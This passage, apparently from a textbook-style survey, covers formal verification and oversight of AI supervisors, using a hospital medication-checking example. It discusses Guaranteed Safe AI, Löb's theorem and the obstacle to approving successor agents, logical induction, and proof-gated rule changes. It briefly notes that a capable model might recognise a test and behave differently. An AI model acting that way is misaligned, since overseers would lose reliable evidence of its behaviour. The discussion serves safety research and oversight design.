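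The results show that the released test is easy. Simple symbolic repairs solved all 336 tasks, as did two of the six language models under both prompt styles. The other four models failed 1,054 times, but only 36 of those failures were permitted edits that missed the target. In the rest, the model broke the required format or ran out of space.

But the program was good at detecting damage. Cooper and colleagues deliberately wrote a circular exception that removed the contradicted prediction in all 36 revision tasks. In 34 of them, the exception also removed predictions that should have survived, and the program rejected all 34. A hospital could use the same method to list every patient whose orders a proposed exception would affect, and ask a pharmacist to review it.

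### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose requiring certificates for what an AI system does in the world, as well as for single outputs. Their approach has three components:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A *specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* supplies a checkable proof that the system satisfies the specification in the world model, or that the chance of a violation is below a stated limit.

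The earlier sedative example is simple enough to illustrate all three. The world model is the rules for how the patient's sedative level rises and falls, and the specification requires the level to stay below 4. Suppose a trained network decides each hour whether to give a dose, based only on the current level and the amount due to take effect in the next hour.

The certificate is the shield's list of the seven states from which a violation is still avoidable. The checker confirms that the patient starts in one of these states and that all of them are below level 4. It then runs the network on each state, without examining the network's weights, and confirms that the decision leads to another state on the list. By induction, the level never reaches 4, however long the network stays in control.

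The best argument for this approach is that testing can't provide the same assurance. To show with 95% confidence that a controller fails less than once in a million cases, a hospital would need about three million trials without a failure, and the result would apply only to similar cases. A capable model might also recognise a test and behave differently. A proof covers every case that the world model allows, including those that nobody thought to test. People still have to examine the world model and the specification, but these can be readable, unlike billions of weights.

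Andrew Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a proof concerns symbols and not the physical world. Dickson argues that bodies and societies are too complicated to model precisely enough for strong guarantees, and that nobody can measure their starting conditions accurately. A proof about a physical device also requires continued inspection, because the device can wear out or someone can alter it. Proving that "no patient comes to harm because of the assistant" on a hospital ward would require a model of how tired nurses read its messages.

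Supporters reply that the world model can give a range of possible outcomes instead of a precise prediction, as the shield did for patients who clear the sedative slowly. The system can also compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a verified fallback when they differ. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, derive limits on the probability of harm when the correct world model is unknown but is among the candidates considered.

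None of these replies covers an effect that every candidate model leaves out, such as an unknown drug interaction. Wider ranges also mean withholding more safe doses. The objection therefore seems right about an assistant that gives open-ended advice. It is much weaker for an infusion pump, which has few possible actions and a well-studied effect, so a rough but cautious model may be enough.

Progress since the proposal has been fastest in writing proofs. The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days and 13 million lines of Lean, so proving that a pump's software follows its specification may soon take little effort. Work on the other components includes David and colleagues' contracts, which specify what a security-testing agent may do on a network, and Skurka and colleagues' monitor, which learns ranges of probabilities from simulated runs. But a simulation is itself a model of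 the world. The hospital would still have to measure how slowly patients with liver disease clear a sedative, because better proof-writing would not reveal it.

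## Trusting the supervisor's own reasoning and changing its rules

A checker can accept or reject one certificate without establishing anything about later ones. But a hospital that wants to replace its supervisor with a more powerful version may want to know in advance that whatever the new version proves about an order will be true. Two theorems of logic limit how much the old supervisor can help with that decision.

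Both theorems apply to theories with enough arithmetic to describe their own proofs. The hospital's three rules use only comparison, addition and lookup, so the theorems don't affect them. But a supervisor that must reason about programs that search for proofs, including its own successor, needs that arithmetic.

### Gödel's second theorem

Let T be the supervisor's theory, meaning its axioms and everything that follows from them. We assume a program can recognise the axioms, and that T includes Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Sentences and proofs are finite strings of symbols, so we can number them, and "this is a proof of A" becomes a statement about numbers. We write □A for "T has a proof of A" and ⊥ for a contradiction such as 0 ≠ 0, so ¬□⊥ means T is consistent.

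Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is that if T is consistent, T can't prove ¬□⊥. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* gives the argument:

1. There is a sentence G that T proves equivalent to ¬□G, so G is true exactly when T has no proof of it.
2. If T proved G, it would also prove □G, since it can confirm any particular proof. But it would prove ¬□G too, from the equivalence. A consistent T therefore doesn't prove G.
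3. T can carry out step 2 itself, so it proves ¬□⊥ → ¬□G.
4. If T also proved ¬□⊥, it would prove ¬□G and therefore G. By step 2, T would then be inconsistent.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* stresses that provability is always relative to a system, and a theory stronger than a given theory T may well prove that T is consistent. That proof won't reassure anyone who doubts T, because the stronger theory assumes more. A proof inside T would be no better, since an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency.

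### Löb's theorem

Consistency isn't enough for the hospital, because a consistent theory can still prove falsehoods. The hospital wants □A → A for every sentence A, so that anything T proves is true. Logicians call this a *reflection principle*. Martin Löb proved in 1955 that

if T proves □A → A, then T proves A.

Let A be "100 grams of paracetamol is acceptable for this patient". By Löb's theorem, the supervisor can prove the seemingly harmless statement "if I have a proof of A, then A is true" only if it can also prove that 100 grams is acceptable.

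The derivation uses three facts about □:

- *P1:* if T proves A, then T proves □A.
- *P2:* T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- *P3:* T proves □A → □□A.

It also uses the *diagonal lemma*, which gives sentences that refer to their own provability, like G above. Here it gives a sentence S equivalent to "if T has a proof of S, then A".

| Step | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S ↔ (□S → A) | Diagonal lemma |
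| 2 | S → (□S → A) | Half of step 1 |
| 3 | □(S → (□S → A)) | Step 2 and P1 |
| 4 | □S → □(□S → A) | Step 3 and P2 |
| 5 | □S → (□□S → □A) | Step 4 and P2 |
| 6 | □S → □□S | P3 |
| 7 | □S → □A | Steps 5 and 6 |
| 8 | □A → A | The assumption |
| 9 | □S → A | Steps 7 and 8 |
| 10 | S | Steps 1 and 9 |
| 11 | □S | Step 10 and P1 |
| 12 | A | Steps 9 and 11 |

The first seven steps work for any A. Step 8 uses the assumption, and from there T can prove S and then A.

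The textbook compares this with Curry's paradox, which uses the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". If the sentence is true, then what it states holds, so Santa Claus exists. That is just what the sentence states, so the sentence is true and Santa Claus exists. T can't reproduce the paradox because it can't define truth for its own sentences. But it can define provability, and the same reasoning applied to provability gives a theorem.

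Gödel's second theorem follows directly from Löb's. "T is consistent" is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥, so if T proved it, T would also prove ⊥. Likewise, if T proved □A → A for every A, it would prove every sentence. A consistent supervisor therefore can't prove the general claim that whatever it proves is true.

### Approving a successor

Suppose supervisor 2 searches much faster than supervisor 1 but uses the same theory T. Supervisor 2 allows an order only after finding a proof in T that the order is acceptable. Before handing over, supervisor 1 has to prove that every order supervisor 2 allows will be acceptable.

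Supervisor 1 can analyse supervisor 2's code and prove that if supervisor 2 allows an order x, then it is provable that x is acceptable. To conclude that x is acceptable, supervisor 1 also needs the reflection principle for that sentence, which says that if it is provable that x is acceptable, then x is acceptable. By Löb's theorem, supervisor 1 can prove this only for orders it can already prove acceptable, so it can't guarantee in general that the orders supervisor 2 allows are acceptable.

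Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. They studied agents that approve building very similar agents, which approve others in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, explain that the first agent can't avoid the problem by working out everything its successor will do, because a successor it could predict that completely wouldn't be any smarter. It has to reason about the successor in general terms, and the natural argument ("my successor reasons as I do, and my reasoning is sound") leads to inconsistency.

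Accepting a single conclusion is different if the supervisor has the proof. Write Prf(n, A) for "the number n encodes a proof of A". For any particular n, T proves Prf(n, A) → A:

- If n does encode a proof of A, then T proves A, and the implication follows.
- If it doesn't, T can confirm this by calculation. The "if" part is then false, so the implication holds.

The claim □A → A is about an unspecified n, so a proof of it in T would have to rule out infinitely many numbers one at a time, which no finite proof can do.

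The hospital can therefore let supervisor 2 search for proofs and have the old checker examine each one before the order takes effect. Neither supervisor then has to prove that T is sound, but people still have to trust T and the checker, and the checker has to check every proof.

Supervisor 1 can also approve some successors in advance. Suppose supervisor 2 keeps a running total of paracetamol and blocks any order that would take the total above 4 grams. The proof that this works is by induction on the list of orders, like David and colleagues' proof about contracts, and it doesn't depend on whether T's theorems are true. The obstacle arises when the only reason to expect a successor to make good decisions is that it will have proofs for them.

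### Ladders of stronger theories

One response is to give the supervisor a stronger theory than its successor's. Let T₀ be T, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus the reflection principle for Tₙ. A supervisor that uses T₅ can prove that whatever T₄ proves is true, so it can approve a successor that uses T₄. But the theory gets weaker at every handover, and after five handovers the hospital is back at T₀.

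The ladder doesn't have to stop at the finite stages. We can combine them all into a theory T_ω, add the reflection principle for that, and continue through the *ordinals*, which extend counting beyond the finite numbers. Alan Turing studied such sequences and conjectured that every theorem of arithmetic follows at some stage. According to *Feferman's completeness theorem* (2024), Solomon Feferman proved in 1962 that this is true for a stronger principle, *uniform reflection*. Turing's version covers one sentence at a time, while the uniform version covers a formula φ for all numbers at once:

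for every x, if T has a proof of φ(x), then φ(x).

Feferman's theorem shows that every truth of arithmetic can be proved by some infinite sequence of stages, each of which trusts the ones before it, but identifying such a sequence is harder than identifying the truths themselves. Beyond the finite stages, a program has to describe the order in which they come, and different programs for the same ordinal can give different theorems. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) explains that Feferman used a technique of Turing's that encodes the truth of the desired sentence in that program. We may already need to know that the sentence is true to know that the program describes a genuine ordering. Feferman therefore emphasised that the result had limited significance for what we can come to know.

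Someone also has to justify each new rung of the ladder. The textbook quotes a 1951 lecture in which Gödel observed that anyone who sees that a set of axioms is correct also sees that it is consistent, an insight that can't be derived from the axioms. A logician at the hospital could therefore add T's consistency as an axiom, but the justification would be the logician's own judgement that T is correct.

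### Probabilities instead of proofs

Löb's theorem is about proof, so a system that only assigns probabilities might escape it. Paul Christiano and colleagues took this approach in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013). They gave a system a symbol P for its own probabilities and required that, for all fractions a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1.

The system is thus certain of its own probabilities to any desired precision, but it isn't required to know them exactly. Consider a sentence L equivalent to "P(L) is less than 1/2":

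- If P(L) were below 1/2, the system would be certain of that. It would then be certain of L, so P(L) would be 1.
- If P(L) were above 1/2, the system would be certain of that too. It would then be certain that L is false, so P(L) would be 0.
- So P(L) is exactly 1/2. The system is certain that P(L) is within any given distance of 1/2, but not which side of it P(L) falls on, and no contradiction follows.

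Christiano and colleagues proved that such assignments of probability exist, but the proof doesn't provide a program to compute one.

Avoiding Löb's theorem also doesn't show that a system can trust its successor. Soares and Fallenstein report that many of the Gödelian obstacles carry over to early probabilistic logics. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem fails for probabilistic reasoning, but add that he gave no positive result about successors.

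Garrabrant and colleagues obtained a positive result about self-trust in *Logical Induction* (2016). A *logical inductor* assigns probabilities to sentences and updates them each day while a theorem prover slowly produces proofs. We can treat each probability as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the sentence is true. The inductor must set prices so that no trader following an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

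This requirement leads to a form of self-trust. Write Pₙ for the probabilities on day n, and let m be a later day. Roughly,

Pₙ(φ, given that Pₘ(φ) > p) is at least about p,

with an error that shrinks towards zero as n grows. If the inductor supposes that it will later give φ a probability above 90%, it already gives φ about 90% or more on that supposition. Otherwise, a trader could repeatedly buy tickets cheaply and sell them later at the higher price. This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, because the inductor expects its later probabilities to be reliable without proving that they will be.

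This guarantee is of little use to a hospital. It holds in the long run but gives no useful limit on next week's error. The known algorithm is also far too slow for practical use. The guarantee covers only later stages of the same algorithm, so it doesn't extend to a replacement with a different design. It also concerns logical sentences, so it doesn't help with a false allergy label.

Demski and colleagues instead define trust this way: one agent trusts another if, given the chance, it wouldn't prefer to modify the other. Suppose an agent chooses its entire plan in one calculation, and results depend only on the plan's outward effects. This agent never strictly prefers a plan that involves modifying itself, because some plan without the modification has the same effects. Demski and colleagues find this theorem unsatisfying because the agent never has to rely on a later choice that it can't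 predict. They prove a similar result for an agent that chooses one action at a time by assuming that its separate choices coordinate well, but they call that assumption unjustifiable and look for weaker ones.

Trust in this sense isn't evidence of accuracy. A supervisor that treats every penicillin label as correct could expect good results from its allergy rule and so have no preference for changing it.

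### Testing soundness against the world

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the obstacle comes from expecting logic alone to guarantee true conclusions. Whether a theory's conclusions are true depends on what its symbols refer to, and the rules for manipulating symbols don't determine that. A chess program that lacks the rule for castling will draw false conclusions about some games, however good its logic is. The essay therefore proposes that an agent treat the soundness of its reasoning as an uncertain belief about the world, test that belief, and change its logic or its interpretation of the symbols when a conclusion turns out false. An agent that already relies on proofs in a logic L can then rely on them equally when another agent supplies them.

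A critic in the comments raised several objections:

- Adding "L is sound" to L produces a stronger logic, L′. An agent with L′ can approve successors that use L, but not successors that use L′, so it still can't approve its equals. Adding "L is sound, and so is L with this very statement added" would usually make the logic inconsistent.
- The essayist agrees that Löb's theorem is correct and that the agent reasons as it did before. It is then unclear how the new belief affects the agent's decisions.
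- Agents often can't check whether a logic matches what it describes, because it may describe remote parts of the world or facts about numbers that no program can compute.

The essayist replied that both agents would accept only proofs in L, so neither would have to approve L′, and that a definition of trust is faulty if it doesn't let an agent trust itself. The critic answered that an agent limited to L couldn't prove in L that delegating was safe. Much later, the critic conceded that it had been a mistake to insist on a definition of trust that makes Löb's theorem an obstacle, and that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had presented it only as an apparent one. The critic still didn't claim to understand the proposal.

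The essayist seems right about what a hospital should do. A proof about T wouldn't reveal a wrong allergy label or a bad translation, but checks against patients and written test cases can. The critic is right, though, that tests don't supply the missing guarantee. A sample can miss rare errors, and a more powerful successor may draw kinds of conclusions that the sample didn't include. The hospital should therefore keep checking individual proofs and sampling results after the handover.

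### Changing rules through a gate

Most changes to a supervisor are much smaller than a full replacement. Somebody adds a rule, corrects a maximum dose or writes an exception. In computing, *reflection* is a program's ability to inspect and modify itself, which is a different idea from a reflection principle. Amin argues that reflection earned a bad reputation because nobody could check the modifications, and proposes "reasonable reflection", in which each modification has to come with evidence. The design has three parts:

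- The *substrate* is the system that changes, such as a set of rules or an interpreter, a program that runs other programs.
- The *gate* is a small, trusted program that admits or refuses each change.
- The *proposer* supplies a change and the evidence that the gate requires. It can be a person, a language model or a search program, and nobody has to trust it.

Amin's gate checks changes to the rules, whereas Ray's gates check actions. In the main example, the evidence is a Lean-checked proof that the change is a *conservative extension*. Amin's *lean-emerald* defines this as a change after which every call that succeeded under the original rule still gives the same result.

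The substrate is a tower of interpreters. Level 0 runs the user's program, and level 1 holds the rule for how level 0 applies an operation to its inputs. Programs put the operation first, so (+ 1 2) evaluates to 3. The expression (2 3 4) has no value at first, because 2 isn't an operation.

A proposer now submits a new rule for level 1. If the first item is a number, multiply it by the others. Otherwise, use the old rule. The proof that this is conservative has two cases:

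1. If the first item is a number, the old rule gave no result, so there is nothing to preserve.
2. If it isn't a number, the new rule passes the call to the old one, so the result is the same.

The gate allows the change. (2 3 4) now evaluates to 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, and (+ 1 2) still evaluates to 3.

A second proposal doubles every numerical result. (+ 1 2) would then evaluate to 6 instead of 3, so no valid proof of conservative extension can exist, and the gate rejects the change. When *lean-emerald* runs without the proof requirement, it installs both changes, and the results are 48 and 6.

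The proofs in *lean-emerald* compare each new rule with the original one. Because the original gave (2 3 4) no value, a rule that multiplies the numbers to give 24 is conservative over it, and a later rule that adds them to give 9 would be too. But the later rule would break any program that had come to rely on 24. A hospital should therefore compare each change with the rules now in force.

In Amin's *lean-grey*, each level has a policy for admitting changes, and programs can replace that policy from the level above. Amin proved that the tower remains a conservative extension as long as every policy in it, and every policy available to install, admits only conservative changes whatever the current rules are. This condition is necessary because if one level has a policy that accepts everything, a program can install a rule that makes basic operations return 0.

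The limits on self-trust apply here too, since each level can verify changes to the level below but not to itself. Amin compares this structure to the ladder of reflection principles, but hasn't yet formalised the expected theorem that no program in the tower can verify the safety condition for the whole tower. In a hospital, the top level has to be people. Whoever proposes a rule shouldn't also be able to relax the requirements for approving it.

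### What the conservative test leaves out

The test for conservative extension checks only that a rule change preserves old results, not whether the old or new results are right. Multiplication passed in Amin's example, but addition would also have passed, as would a rule that made (2 3 4) evaluate to 7.

Suppose the hospital's supervisor sends orders for unlisted drugs to a pharmacist and gives a verdict on every other order. The table shows four possible changes.

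| Change | Verdicts affected | Conservative? | Good change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| List a new drug, with a maximum dose ten times too high | None → allow | Yes | No |
| Lower the maximum for some drugs in kidney failure | Allow → block | No | Yes |
| Ignore a penicillin label after a reliable negative allergy test | Block → allow | No | Yes |
| Double every maximum dose | Block → allow | No | No |

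The first change alters no earlier verdict, so the gate would admit it, and the supervisor would then allow overdoses that a pharmacist might have caught. The kidney rule fixes a real gap, but it has to change some verdicts from "allow" to "block", so a strict gate would reject it. Correcting a rule that gives a wrong verdict requires changing that verdict, so a gate that admits only conservative changes makes every existing mistake permanent.

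A more useful test lets the proposer declare which verdicts may change. Let V(x) be the current verdict on a case x, which includes the order, the patient's record and the doses given so far. Let V′(x) be the verdict under the new rules, and let D be the declared set of cases. The proposer has to prove that

V′(x) = V(x) for every x outside D.

When D is empty, this means that no verdict changes. For the kidney rule, D contains the orders for the affected drugs in patients whose records show kidney failure. The proof is short if the new rule applies only to those cases and no other rule uses its result. But if another rule allows a second painkiller whenever the supervisor has blocked the first, the kidney rule could also change the verdict on the second. The proof would then fail, and the proposer would have to add the affected orders for the second drug to D.

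The checker can verify this proof without relying on any general claim about its own soundness, because it is given the whole proof. Pharmacists then have to judge whether the new verdicts inside D are right.

### Approving a change to the hospital's rules

For the kidney rule, a hospital could proceed as follows:

1. *Write down the change.* The proposer submits the exact old and new rules, the medical evidence, and the set D. D must include cases that had no verdict before, since mistakes like the tenfold maximum occur there.
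2. *Check the translation.* A pharmacist who hasn't seen the formal rule writes test cases from the medical guidance, including borderline ones. The supervisor has to give the expected verdict on each.
3. *Verify the proof.* The checker confirms that nothing outside D changes. If the proof fails, the proposer narrows the rule or enlarges D.
4. *Look for side effects inside D.* A solver searches for contradictions with other rules, exceptions that never settle, and substitute doses that break another rule.
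5. *Replay past orders.* Suppose the new rule would have blocked 130 of last year's orders that the supervisor allowed, and reviewers judge that 90 of these were unacceptable and 40 were fine. The rule is then worthwhile if a miss does more than 40/90, or about 0.44, times as much harm as a false block.
6. *Get approval from someone else.* A pharmacist and a doctor who didn't propose the change sign it. A language model can draft the rule and the proof, but neither the model nor the supervisor can approve them. Changes to this procedure need approval from a separate committee.
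7. *Run the rule silently.* For a trial period, the supervisor records what the new rule would do without acting on it. This can reveal problems that last year's orders didn't, such as a new laboratory system that reports kidney function in different units.
8. *Switch over and recheck.* The supervisor withdraws approvals that relied on the old rule and checks those orders again. The hospital keeps the old version so that it can restore it, and reviews a sample of the new overrides.

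Some changes can't wait for the full procedure. If a regulator warns that a drug is dangerous in kidney failure, the hospital can immediately send every affected order to a pharmacist. This temporary rule also changes verdicts, but it doesn't automatically block treatment or let the supervisor allow a dangerous dose. The hospital needs enough pharmacists to review the orders promptly. It must also give the rule an expiry date, so that somebody has to put a permanent rule through the full procedure.
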